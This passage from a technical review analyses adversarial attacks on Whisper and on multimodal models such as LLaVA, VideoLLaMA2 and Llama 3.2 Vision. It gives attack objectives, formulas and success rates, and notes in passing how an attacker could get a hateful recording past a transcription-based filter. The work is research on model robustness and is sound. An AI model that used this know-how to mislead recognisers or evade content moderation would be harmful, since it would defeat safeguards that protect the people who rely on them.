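Gao and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in *MORE*, attacking the five multilingual sizes on 500 utterances from LibriSpeech and 500 from LJ-Speech, a collection of recordings by a single reader. On LibriSpeech at what they call 35 dB, PGD produced error rates of 93.17% for tiny and 33.33% for large. At 30 dB, the rates rose to 96.22% and 47.93%. The large model did somewhat better on LJ-Speech, with error rates of 26.54% at 35 dB and 42.87% at 30 dB.

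Many of the published transcripts are nonsense that sounds a little like the original speech. After a PGD attack, "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character" is transcribed as "of Rutland who tried before gallopy was ventenies for contemporary priorath probes". VMI-FGSM, a more elaborate attack that uses variance tuning, produces a sentence that starts with "Roman plight".

The 33.33% can't be compared directly with Olivier and Raj's 45.3% to show that the large model has become harder to attack, because the two studies score transcripts differently. Gao and colleagues cut each output to the length of the reference and cap the word error rate at 100%. In the earlier example, where "stop the car" becomes "stop the car thank you for watching", the ordinary word error rate is 133%, but after the cut it is zero. The cut can also raise the score. If the output is "uh stop the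 car", the ordinary rate is 33%, for one inserted word. Cutting it to three words leaves "uh stop the", which has one insertion and one deletion, or 67%.

The budgets differ too, even where both studies label them 35 dB. Gao and colleagues equate an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.002 with 35 dB, while Olivier and Raj equate a limit of 0.005 with 38 dB. On the same recordings, a limit 2.5 times smaller should give an SNR about 8 dB higher, so by Olivier and Raj's conversion 0.002 would be about 46 dB. The amplitude limits are safer to compare, so the next table orders the LibriSpeech results for PGD by that limit.

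| Whisper model | 0.0015 (Olivier and Raj) | 0.002 (Gao and colleagues) | 0.0035 (Gao and colleagues) | 0.005 (Olivier and Raj) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 104% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 107% |
| base | 96.7% | 88.7% | 93.9% | 102% |
| small | 77.4% | 75.2% | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| medium | 49.3% | 64.8% | 78.8% | 63.3% |
| large | 38.8% | 33.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

The two studies largely agree when their results are arranged this way. As expected from the cap, the figures for tiny and base are lower in the middle columns. Medium is the exception, because Gao and colleagues got a much higher error rate with a limit of 0.0035 than Olivier and Raj did with 0.005. The two groups used different software and numbers of recordings, and either difference could be responsible.

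*MORE* also reports clean-speech results inconsistently. In the table for 35 dB, the base model has a clean error rate of 4.90% on LibriSpeech and 3.77% on LJ-Speech. In the table for 30 dB, these two values are reversed, as are the two for the large model. Clean speech has no perturbation, so the rows should be identical, and one table probably has the entries swapped. The discrepancy is at most 1.13 percentage points, which is negligible compared with losses of 30 points or more, but it affects the ratio of a model's error rate under attack to its clean error rate.

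Gao and colleagues' comparison also shows that refinements of PGD mostly don't improve on plain PGD when the attacker has the model's weights. Plain PGD did the most damage in 12 of the 20 combinations of model size, dataset and budget, and the speech mask, SAGO, never came first. This fits with the refinements being meant mainly for transfer to other models.

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking on Whisper small. On 999 LibriSpeech utterances, 50 steps of PGD raised the error rate from 4.75% to 61.06%, the momentum method MI-FGSM raised it to 77.65%, and VMI-FGSM to 78.84%. For each attack, they chose the strongest setting that kept three automatic ratings of audio quality at 2.5 or above (the clean recordings scored between 3.07 and 3.76), rather than holding the size of the perturbation constant. The methods may therefore have added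 different amounts of noise, so the ranking doesn't show which one raises the error rate most for a given amount.

### Are larger models more robust, or only more accurate to begin with?

Larger models make fewer errors on clean speech, but that difference is too small to explain their advantage under attack. In Olivier and Raj's table, tiny's error rate is 4.2 points higher than large's on clean speech and nearly 58 points higher under PGD at 35 dB. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) recommends measuring robustness by subtracting the clean error rate from the error rate under attack. By that measure, the attack adds 97.2 points to tiny's error rate and 43.7 to large's.

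Subtracting the clean error rate from the attacked one is a better guide to how many words the attack has spoiled than dividing by it, because the ratio mostly reflects how low the clean error rate was. The attack multiplies tiny's error rate by about 18 and large's by about 28, which makes large look more fragile, the opposite of what subtraction shows. But a model that starts at 5.8% would need an error rate of 164% to match a 28-fold increase.

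The large model is more robust than tiny, at least against PGD, even when the attacker has a higher limit against large. With a limit of 0.005, large has an error rate of 49.2%, less than half of tiny's error rate with a limit of 0.0015.

The gap between the medium and large models depends on how well PGD searches. In Gao and colleagues' tests, PGD's result falls by 31 points, from 64.77% on medium to 33.33% on large. Their own attack, MORE, adds a second stage meant to lengthen the transcript. Under the same limit, it reaches 64.04% on medium and 53.72% on large, which narrows the gap to 10 points even though the scoring ignores the extra length. PGD evidently missed much of the possible damage on the large model but little on the medium one.

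Running an attack for more steps can also raise the error rate. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, attacked a non-autoregressive recogniser, pushing its output towards chosen sentences. With a limit of 0.01, seven steps of PGD produced a word error rate of 63.63% against the true text, and 500 steps produced 97.81%. A larger network may simply need a longer or better search. The published figures for Whisper large are best read as a lower bound on the damage an attacker with the weights can do, since nobody has shown that a stronger search would do no more.

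There is also no sign that size protects specifically against attacks. The models rank in the same order under white noise as under PGD, and at 40 dB the numbers are nearly the same. Shah and colleagues found that larger recognisers tended to be more robust than smaller ones, even those trained on much more data, but their finding covers 114 kinds of disturbance, including echo and changes of speed, and adversarial noise is a small part of these. Larger models may simply be better at transcribing speech through noise of any kind.

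### Other languages and newer recognisers

English audiobooks are among the easiest material for a recogniser. For other languages, Olivier and Raj tried an attack on multilingual Whisper that needs less computation. Unless the user specifies a language, the model first predicts which one the recording is in, and the rest of the transcript depends on that prediction. They used PGD with 30 steps and a perturbation at 45 dB to push this single prediction towards English, Tagalog or Serbian. The attack targets a language but no particular transcript, and it doesn't directly lower the likelihood of the reference.

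The attack on language detection was tested on Whisper medium with 100 sentences in each of seven languages. The word error rate went above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which have little training data in Whisper. It could reach 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian, and it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points for English and Italian. The transcripts in the less common languages were mostly a meaningless mixture of the true language and the false one. Setting the language by hand would prevent this attack, but not attacks on the transcript itself.

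Whisper is no more robust to these attacks in Mandarin than in English. Liao and colleagues tested it on the Mandarin recordings in AISHELL-1, measuring character rather than word error rates because written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Whisper small's character error rate rose from 6.29% on clean speech to 69.01% under PGD and 80.36% under VMI-FGSM.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) reports results for two versions of Whisper released since 2022, large-v3 and the faster large-v3-turbo. Their word error rates were 2.2% and 3.3% on ordinary LibriSpeech, and 33.3% and 34.5% on a set of adversarially perturbed recordings. These figures are close to the older large model's, so the newer training doesn't appear to have solved the problem. Privately retrained versions are no safer by default. Nafez and colleagues raised the average error rate of a group of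 them from 16.4% to 92.6% using perturbations made on the public models.

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) ran the widest test of recent recognisers in *GhostPrefix*, attacking 13 open models from four families. They put about one second of prepared sound before the speech and reached a word error rate of 118%. Their untargeted version is an encoder attack, which pushes the encoder's output away from its normal values without using the probability of the reference. It therefore shows that these models are vulnerable, but not how well the likelihood method works on them.

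The evidence on transcription is thinner for language models that accept sound. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an untargeted attack on Qwen2-Audio, used as a speech recogniser on four-second LibriSpeech clips. Noise optimised for 5,000 steps did much more harm than uniform random noise of similar size. But the paper reports the harm in perplexity, which is based on token probabilities and can't be converted into a number of wrong words.

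### What the word error rate misses

Word error rate doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning of a sentence. If a doctor says "medicine" and the recogniser writes "medication", a reader loses nothing, but the word error rate is the same as if the doctor had said "celebration" and the meaning had been lost. The example is from *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), a study of speakers whose condition makes their speech hard to recognise. The problem also arises with other speech. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which word error rates correlated poorly with people's judgements of transcripts.

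For an untargeted attack, the difference between two completely wrong transcripts can matter more than the difference between word error rates of 60% and 80%. The sentence about Rutland and "gallopy" and the Portuguese subtitling credit are both complete failures by word error rate, but an attacker who wants to avoid attention would much prefer the subtitling credit because it is fluent.

*Lost in Transcription* tries to capture this with a separate hallucination error rate for invented content. On the adversarial recordings, large-v3 had a hallucination error rate of 49.8% and a word error rate of 33.3%. On recordings of air traffic control, the rates were 17.6% and 65.3%. The air traffic recordings are full of numbers, which can be written in many ways, and this inflates the word error rate. Word error rate alone would make the adversarial recordings look about half as harmful as the air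 traffic ones, although they led to almost three times as much invented content.

Other measures address particular faults of the word error rate. The character error rate gives partial credit for near misses. Writing "zaviour" for "Xavier" counts as three character edits out of six, whereas the word error rate counts the whole word as wrong. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, compared measures with human judgements of English transcripts and recommend using the character error rate together with a measure of distance in meaning. For runaway transcripts, one alternative listed in *WER is Unaware* (2025) is the match error rate, which divides the number of errors by the errors plus the correctly recognised words. The "thank you for watching" example then has four errors out of seven, or 57%. This score can't exceed 100%, even with the invented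 words left in.

*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) claims to increase word error rates by up to 980%. This is a relative increase, from 0.5 to 5.4, and although the paper calls these numbers word error rates, they appear to be wrong words per recording. In one example, one of the two older recognisers attacked, DeepSpeech or Kaldi, transcribed "never mind about that" as "no i about that", getting two of the four words wrong.

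A high error rate counts as damage to the recogniser only if people can still understand the recording. Liao and colleagues checked this for their own attack, which alters speech features to lower the likelihood of the reference transcript, then rebuilds the audio from the altered features. Whisper small had a word error rate of 75.43% on the attacked audio. Ten volunteers who transcribed the same kind of audio had an error rate of 5.47%, about the same as Whisper small's rate on clean speech.

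The tables for Whisper give only averages over recordings. An error rate of 33% could mean that every transcript lost a third of its words, or that a third of the transcripts were useless and the rest were intact. An attacker trying to get one hateful recording past a filter would need to know which is true. In the first case, the banned phrase might survive in any upload, while in the second, the attacker could run Whisper on each altered file and upload only those with useless transcripts.

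## Does the same attack work on multimodal language models?

An attacker can use PGD to lower the likelihood of a multimodal language model's correct answer, just as for a speech recogniser's transcript. But a speech recogniser has to get every word of a recording right and relies almost entirely on the sound, while a multimodal model often needs only one or two correct words and may be able to guess them without the attacked input. For example, if someone asks what colour the banana in a photo is, the model can answer "yellow" without using the photo.

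### Lowering the likelihood of answers about images

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an image-reading model and open version of the Flamingo architecture, this way in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that they could completely control its captions with changes of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Untargeted attacks also had high success rates on captions and on answers to questions.

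Fox and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on two newer models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They drew 500 questions from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, and computed a separate perturbation for each image-question pair. They counted an answer as correct if it matched a human answer, contained one, or was contained in one. The table also gives the net share of correct answers that each model lost.

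| Largest change per pixel | LLaVA accuracy | Correct answers lost | Llama accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 8% | 32.4% | 24% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

The losses are small compared with Whisper's, but the last row suggests that the search was weak. With a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the photo with any other picture, yet LLaVA still got half the questions right. It may have guessed some answers from the question alone, but an attacker who can show it any picture should be able to contradict many of those guesses. Llama's accuracy also rose from 32.4% to 37.4% when the limit increased from 4/255 to 128/255. A thorough search would not do worse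 with a larger limit. But the rise is only slightly more than the sampling error of 3 to 4 points.

Fox and colleagues used between 5 and 30 steps, while Olivier and Raj used 200 on Whisper. They also ran the models in 16-bit precision, which can round very small gradients to zero. Nor is it clear which text they used as the reference. Their formula for the loss includes the image and the question but no correct answer, and they describe the attack as making "the current prediction less likely". If the reference was the model's own output, the attack may have corrected some of the 57% of answers that Llama got wrong on clean images, which would hide part of the damage.

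Fox and colleagues tentatively conclude that Llama is the more robust model, because its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 points and LLaVA's by up to 36. But Llama started at only 42.8%, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of its correct answers, it lost more than LLaVA at every limit up to 16/255. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy for the same model on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues think the gap comes mainly from how they formatted prompts or prepared images. Results from a model that wasn't working properly on clean images are a poor basis for conclusions about its architecture.

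A Meta test cited by Fox and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the small losses. PGD with a limit of 8/255 raised the error rate of Llama Guard 3 Vision on harmful content from 21% to 70%. That model only classifies content as safe or unsafe, so the attacker needs to change just one decision, but the 49-point rise is still much larger than the 9.8-point drop that Fox and colleagues got on Llama 3.2 Vision with the same limit.

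### Attacking the image encoder instead

An encoder attack ignores the answer and moves the encoder's vectors away from their clean values. If $f$ is the encoder, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) used this objective, averaged over the entries of the vectors, against four open models. The attack needed a tiny amount of random noise before the first step, because with no perturbation the distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the search can't start.

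They took images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ran 50 steps of the attack on each, and asked the model for a one-sentence description before and after. The attack counted as a success if a separate language model judged that the two descriptions differed in main idea, object or action. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) on the change to each value, the success rate was 93.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision, 93.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 99.8% on both Granite-Vision and FastVLM. A limit four times as large raised the rates for Phi and Qwen to about 97% but didn't raise them for the other two.

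These rates aren't directly comparable with Fox and colleagues' much lower losses of 8% to 24% at limits up to 16/255, because the tests measure different things. An attack can change the main subject of a model's description while the model still answers "is it daytime?" correctly. Zini and colleagues also don't report how often the judge finds a difference when the image has only random noise added, so some of the successes may be ordinary variation in the descriptions.

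The clear advantage of the encoder attack is that it takes less compute. The encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models, and the attacker doesn't need to compute gradients through the rest. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues' encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. They don't state the slower attack's objective, so it may not have been the likelihood of a reference.

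The encoder attack in *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did much less damage. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model and an image generator to turn a written instruction, such as to make a model fail to recognise a picture, into an image perturbation. For untargeted attacks, the training lowered the cosine similarity between the vectors that 16 versions of the image encoder CLIP produced for clean and altered images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

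Sun and colleagues then tested the result on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they had not used in training. With a limit of 12/255, the model's CIDEr score, which measures how well a caption's wording agrees with captions written by people, fell by 19.3% on MS-COCO and 19.0% on Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. The paper calls these relative losses attack success rates, but they are not the percentage of captions that became wrong. X-Transfer, an earlier method that also used many CLIP encoders, did about equally well, with losses of 21.0% and 18.5%.

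The same method reduced the classification accuracy of four other CLIP encoders by an average of 76.5%. LLaVA also processes images through a CLIP encoder, so a perturbation that badly disrupts such encoders can still leave most of a caption's score intact. The attack was much harder to carry out than Zini and colleagues' because it had no access to LLaVA's weights and didn't tailor its perturbations to individual images. Neither study tested the likelihood objective under the same conditions, so the results don't show which objective works better.

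### Six objectives for one piece of sound

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared the objectives directly. Its main target was VideoLLaMA2, which answers questions about a video from its pictures and soundtrack. The attack changed only the soundtrack, not the pictures or the question.

The attack is a universal perturbation, a single 10-second sound added to every soundtrack and repeated if the video is longer. The sound started as a recording of bells and was adjusted using one training example at a time with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. After every step, the sound was clipped to its limit.

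Their likelihood objective lowers the log-probability of the correct answer with teacher forcing, as in the attacks on Whisper. The encoder objective lowers

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(E_i(x+\delta), E_i(x)\right),$$

where $E_i$ is the $i$-th of the $N$ vectors that the model computes from the sound and passes to the language model.

Three other objectives change attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. One reduces the total attention on video tokens, another increases the attention on audio tokens, and the third pushes all attention weights towards random values. The sixth objective makes the hidden states, the vectors inside the language model's 28 layers, less similar to their values on the clean input. A combined attack adds all six losses.

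For the results below, Hussain and colleagues optimised each perturbation on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of everyday scenes and sounds. They then tested it on AVQA, Music-AVQA (short-answer questions about musical performances) and AVSD (free-form descriptions of people at home). The figures are the share of originally correct answers that became wrong; a language model judged the AVSD answers. The last column gives the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR), which ignores differences in overall volume. At 0 dB, the noise and the signal have equal energy.

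| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | SI-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | 10.27% | 10.74% | 50.43% | −11.48 dB |
| Audio encoder | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% | −1.77 dB |
| Less attention on video | 18.72% | 7.94% | 49.34% | −1.02 dB |
| More attention on audio | 56.21% | 9.81% | 43.85% | 0.33 dB |
| Random attention | 17.24% | 9.81% | 45.67% | 0.05 dB |
| Hidden states | 15.13% | 10.28% | 41.53% | 0.56 dB |
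| All six | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% | −6.23 dB |

On AVQA, the encoder attack reduced the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 11.0%, and the combined attack reduced it to 3.9%. The encoder attack also outperformed the likelihood attack when Hussain and colleagues optimised the perturbations on Music-AVQA, flipping 89.07% of correct answers compared with 16.60%. The hidden-state attack flipped 55.32%.

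The figures for AVSD are hard to interpret because every objective flipped at least 41% of the judgements, including objectives that had little effect on AVQA. Any loud sound might change a free-form description that much, or the judge might be inconsistent. The paper doesn't appear to include a control with random noise or the original bells, which could help tell which explanation is right.

Two of the weaker AVQA results also conflict with the reported accuracies. If the video-attention attack flipped 18.72% of correct answers, accuracy could be at most 82.1%, even if every originally wrong answer became right, but Hussain and colleagues report 92.0%. The random-attention figures conflict in the same way. The results for the likelihood, encoder and combined attacks agree with the accuracies to within about a point, so these conflicts don't affect the main comparison.

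The six objectives may not all contribute to the combined attack's 96.03%. Hussain and colleagues weighted the losses equally, but the attention losses may have had most of the influence because they are sums over every layer and many tokens, whereas a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. The combined attack raised the average attention score on audio tokens from 9.01 to 29.23, higher than the 21.49 produced by the attack designed to increase it.

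### Why the encoder objective might do better

Both objectives have to work through the encoder. Let $E$ be all the audio vectors that the language model receives. By the chain rule, the gradient of either loss is

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_E \mathcal{L}.$$

The first factor describes how the sound changes the vectors. It is the same for both attacks at the same point, but the second factor differs. The encoder objective gives every vector its own direction to move in. The likelihood objective's gradient starts at a few answer tokens, or just one for a multiple-choice question, and passes back through the whole language model. If the soundtrack has little effect on those tokens, very little of the gradient reaches the sound.

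The likelihood gradient also has the weight $1-p_y$ described earlier, which grows as the correct answer becomes less probable. When one perturbation has to work on thousands of questions, the questions the model already gets wrong therefore influence it most.

An attack can keep raising the cross-entropy on questions whose answers it has already flipped, just as it can with the tokens of a transcript. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. Lowering the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.2 on all of them raises the total cross-entropy by about 156 and flips every answer, because at least one other option must exceed 0.2. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.00000001 on just ten questions raises the total by about 177 but flips at most ten answers. Hussain and colleagues keep the perturbation with the best average loss, which in this example would be the second one. The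 cosine objective is less prone to this problem because the cosine for each example can fall only from 1 to −1.

The encoder objective is also the same for every question about a video. With the likelihood objective, a change that lowers the likelihood of the correct answer to one question may raise it for another, so the gradients partly cancel over the training set.

Finally, the model can often answer from the video. The likelihood perturbation has about 14 times as much energy as the soundtrack, yet the model kept about 90% of its correct AVQA answers, if the SI-SNR and success figures come from the same run. That would be hard without relying on the video. This explains why it is difficult to lower the likelihood through the sound, but it makes the encoder attack's success more surprising, because if the video is enough, the model should also be able to ignore a ruined soundtrack. The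 encoder attack must therefore do more than remove information, and its altered vectors seem to mislead the language model.

The encoder attack may work because unusual audio vectors attract the model's attention. Under this attack, the average attention score on audio tokens rose from 9.01 to 13.55, while the score on video tokens fell from 15.50 to 13.96. But the hidden-state attack also raised the audio score to 13.55 and flipped only 15.13% of answers, so greater attention to audio can't be the whole explanation.

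Other evidence suggests that the damage happens early in the language model. When Hussain and colleagues applied the hidden-state objective to only the first ten layers, it flipped 32.85% of answers, more than twice as many as when they applied it to all 28. It flipped only 2.62% when they applied it to the last ten. The audio-attention objective also flipped far more answers in the first ten layers (39.75%) than in the last ten (2.04%), though it worked best on all 28. The encoder objective fits this pattern because it acts on the vectors just before they enter the early layers.

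### Longer optimisation changes the ranking

All these explanations assume that the likelihood objective is weaker. Hussain and colleagues also report nine runs of the likelihood attack on AVQA with different amounts of training, and those results suggest otherwise.

| Training examples | Steps | Passes through the examples | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 121 | 36.76% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 | 64.07% |
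| 1,000 | 372,000 | 372 | 87.00% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 10.27% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 2.16% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 78.82% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 | 93.15% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 1.93% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 20 | 73.64% |

The 10.27% in the main comparison comes from the run with 2,000 examples. Three shorter runs did better, including one with 121,000 steps that flipped 36.76%. The best likelihood run reached 93.15%, higher than the encoder attack's 89.12%. So the low score can't be the most the objective can achieve, and it may be a failed run. Hussain and colleagues note that the success rates are sensitive to the random starting conditions, so one run per objective is a weak basis for ranking them.

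They conclude that long optimisation matters more than a large training set. More steps helped at every set size they tested with more than one step count. But at 200,000 steps, 10,000 examples gave a better result than 1,000, while 20,000 gave almost no success. Neither the number of steps nor the number of passes through the training set predicts the success rate on its own.

The encoder attack was also less reliable than its 89.12% result suggests. In a separate experiment, Hussain and colleagues trained it until its loss stopped improving. It flipped 49.2% of answers with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, 51.89% with 0.7, and 73.51% with 1.0. The first two rates are below those of the best four likelihood runs, and the third is about level with the 73.64% run. These results don't justify reversing the ranking, because the runs differ in length, training data and possibly limits, but they also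 don't support the claim that the encoder is clearly the better target.

### The perturbations are loud

The smallest limit in these experiments, 0.3, is 150 times the 0.002 that Gao and colleagues used on Whisper. The encoder perturbation has an SI-SNR of −1.77 dB, which means it has 1.5 times as much energy as the soundtrack. Relative to the original sound, it has nearly 5,000 times the energy of a 35 dB perturbation like those Olivier and Raj used, and the likelihood perturbation has about 44,000 times as much. Anyone listening to the video would hear these sounds clearly.

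Hussain and colleagues nevertheless describe their attacks as having low perceptual distortion, partly based on LPIPS, a measure designed to compare images, which they apply to spectrograms of the audio. In the same summary, they highlight success rates of up to 96% and distortion as low as an LPIPS of 0.08 with a positive SI-SNR, but no single attack in the main comparison achieves both. The attack with a 96.03% success rate has an LPIPS of 0.14 and an SI-SNR of −6.23 dB. Among attacks with a positive SI-SNR, the highest success rate is 56.21%.

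The objectives are also hard to compare because their perturbations differ in loudness. The likelihood perturbation is almost 10 dB louder than the encoder perturbation, which should have helped it, but it flipped far fewer answers in the main comparison. This is another sign that the optimisation went badly. A comparison at equal loudness would need the long likelihood runs, but the paper gives only one SI-SNR for the likelihood objective.

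These results are also weak evidence of what an attacker can do to a single video. A shared perturbation has to work on many soundtracks at once, whereas an attacker who optimises for one video can start from the shared perturbation and improve it, so the best per-input attack must do at least as well at the same limit. Even a reliable score of 10% for the shared attack wouldn't show that lowering the likelihood fails on individual inputs.

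### Other sounds and other models

In the main comparison, the encoder attack worked well only on the kind of sound used to optimise it. The perturbation optimised on AVQA flipped 89.12% of answers on AVQA and 12.92% on Music-AVQA. The one optimised on Music-AVQA flipped 89.07% on Music-AVQA and 2.30% on AVQA, so the musical questions are not especially hard to attack. The perturbation depends heavily on the training sounds, even though the encoder objective may not depend on the question.

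Hussain and colleagues also tested the likelihood perturbations on two other models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. They made one perturbation for each of the three models. The table gives the share of correct answers that each perturbation flipped on the model it was made for and on the other two.

| Made for | Flipped on the same model | Flipped on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27% | 4.61% on Qwen 2.5 Omni, 3.62% on Qwen 3 Omni |
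| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 5.10% | 1.97% on VideoLLaMA2, 1.12% on Qwen 3 Omni |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 4.40% | 1.80% on VideoLLaMA2, 3.80% on Qwen 2.5 Omni |

They take this as evidence of limited transfer, but the perturbations barely worked on the models they were made for. A perturbation that flips only 5% of answers on its original model has little effect that could transfer to another. The 93.15% run would have been a better test of transfer.

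For the encoder attack, they measured transfer by the cosine similarity between clean and altered vectors instead of by wrong answers. When the attack was made and tested on the same model's encoder, it had a large effect only on VideoLLaMA2, where the similarity fell to 0.50. The similarity was 0.74 on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 0.93, hardly any change, on Qwen 3 Omni. Across different encoders, the similarities range from 0.62 to 0.96, but the text and the table are inconsistent about which encoder each perturbation came from.

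The perturbations had a very different effect on Whisper large-v2. The encoder perturbation added 95.9 percentage points to its word error rate on LibriSpeech, and the likelihood perturbation added 97.2. Hussain and colleagues conclude that Whisper responds mainly to the amount of distortion, but their figures don't fit this well. The video-attention perturbation is nearly as loud as the encoder one (−1.02 dB compared with −1.77 dB) but added only 10.0 points. The combined perturbation is louder than the encoder one but added 49.1 points. Olivier and Raj also found that Whisper large had a word error rate of just 32.6% with white noise at 0 dB. The type of sound evidently matters, even for a perturbation made on a different model.

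### Comparing the objectives on one input

Hussain and colleagues modelled their encoder objective on VEAttack, a 2025 image attack that perturbs only the vision encoder. Mei, Wang and colleagues, who developed VEAttack, report that this is enough to degrade a model's performance on many different tasks. QAVA, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues published the same year, aims to make one altered image cause errors on several questions, including ones the attacker may not have anticipated. It does this by disrupting the link between the image and the text.

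When the attacker doesn't know the question, attacking the encoder has a practical advantage over lowering the likelihood of one answer. Making "a dog" less likely as the answer to "What animal is this?" may leave the answer to "Is it raining?" unchanged. If the attacker knows the question, however, an encoder attack may waste its budget on changes to the vectors that don't affect the answer, whereas the likelihood gradient measures which changes affect the language model's output.

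A fair test would attack each image or recording separately with both objectives, using the same perturbation limit and enough steps for both to converge. It would include random noise as a control and score every attack on the same questions, including some that neither attack used, where the encoder objective ought to have the advantage. Fox, Zini, Sun, Hussain and their colleagues don't make this comparison. Equal computing time would be a separate test, because an encoder step takes much less computation. In Zini and colleagues' four models, the whole network has between about 5 and 60 times as many parameters as the encoder, so the attacker could take many more encoder steps in the same time.

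## Is it easier than making the model say a chosen sentence?

Olivier and Raj call untargeted attacks "much easier" than targeted ones, because gibberish is good enough. The basic argument needs no experiment. For an input $x$ with reference $y$, let $T_t$ be the set of perturbations within the budget that make the model output the text $t$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any perturbation in

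$$U = \bigcup_{t \neq y} T_t,$$

which contains the success set of every targeted attack on a wrong text. With Whisper's 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, and all but one are wrong, although no small perturbation could produce most of them.

If $\epsilon_t$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces $t$, then the smallest perturbation that causes any error has size

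$$\epsilon_U = \min_{t \neq y} \epsilon_t.$$

So an untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted one, and it needs exactly as large a perturbation as the easiest targeted attack. But we can't tell from the formula how much larger a perturbation a particular sentence needs, or whether gradient steps will find the smallest one.

Nafez and colleagues point out that guaranteeing correct output under perturbation would also rule out targeted attacks, since no wrong text could appear. They neither give a guarantee of this kind nor test targeted attacks. Such a guarantee would stop only attacks that use the kind and size of perturbation it covers, and it would have to rule out every error, however small. A model could pass a test that counts only large rises in the word error rate even if an attacker could still change "can" to "can't" in its output.

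A model that resists attacks aimed at a few chosen sentences can still be made to produce other wrong outputs, so targeted tests alone can overstate its robustness. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) retrained LLaVA's image encoder so that altered images give nearly the same vectors as clean ones. They then tried to force six sentences, including "Sell your stocks", on 25 images each. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded when each pixel value could change by at most 2/255. With the retrained encoder, none succeeded even at 4/255. Untargeted attacks at 4/255 still cut the retrained model's caption score (CIDEr) on MS-COCO from 102.4 to 40.9 and its accuracy on VQA v2 from 68.3% to 30.5%.

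The targeted attack failed even though it ran for 10,000 steps, while the first stage of the untargeted attack ran for only 100 steps for each reference answer. *AdPO* (2025) also used 10,000 steps to make LLaVA say chosen sentences, and had a 100% success rate on the undefended model. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), every version of LLaVA with a robust encoder resisted a targeted attack of 5,000 steps.

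### How Carlini and Wagner force a sentence

Carlini and Wagner developed the standard targeted method for speech on DeepSpeech. For a target $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \, \ell(x + \delta, t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss that the developers would use to train the recogniser to output $t$, and $c$ sets how much the target matters compared with quiet noise. The attacker also caps the loudest sample of the perturbation. The cap starts high, and each time the attack finds a solution, the attacker lowers it and continues until the search finds no quieter one.

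A targeted attack on 100 recordings, with ten random wrong sentences as targets for each, succeeded every time within 5,000 steps. Each extra character in the target made the noise about 0.1 dB louder. One example took about an hour to compute on a graphics card, but computing ten at once reduced that to a few minutes each.

The training loss wastes some of the budget here too. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", the loss still rewards a more certain "A". Carlini and Wagner therefore switched to a margin loss for each slice of audio,

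$$\max\left(\max_{j \neq t} p_j - p_t, \; 0\right),$$

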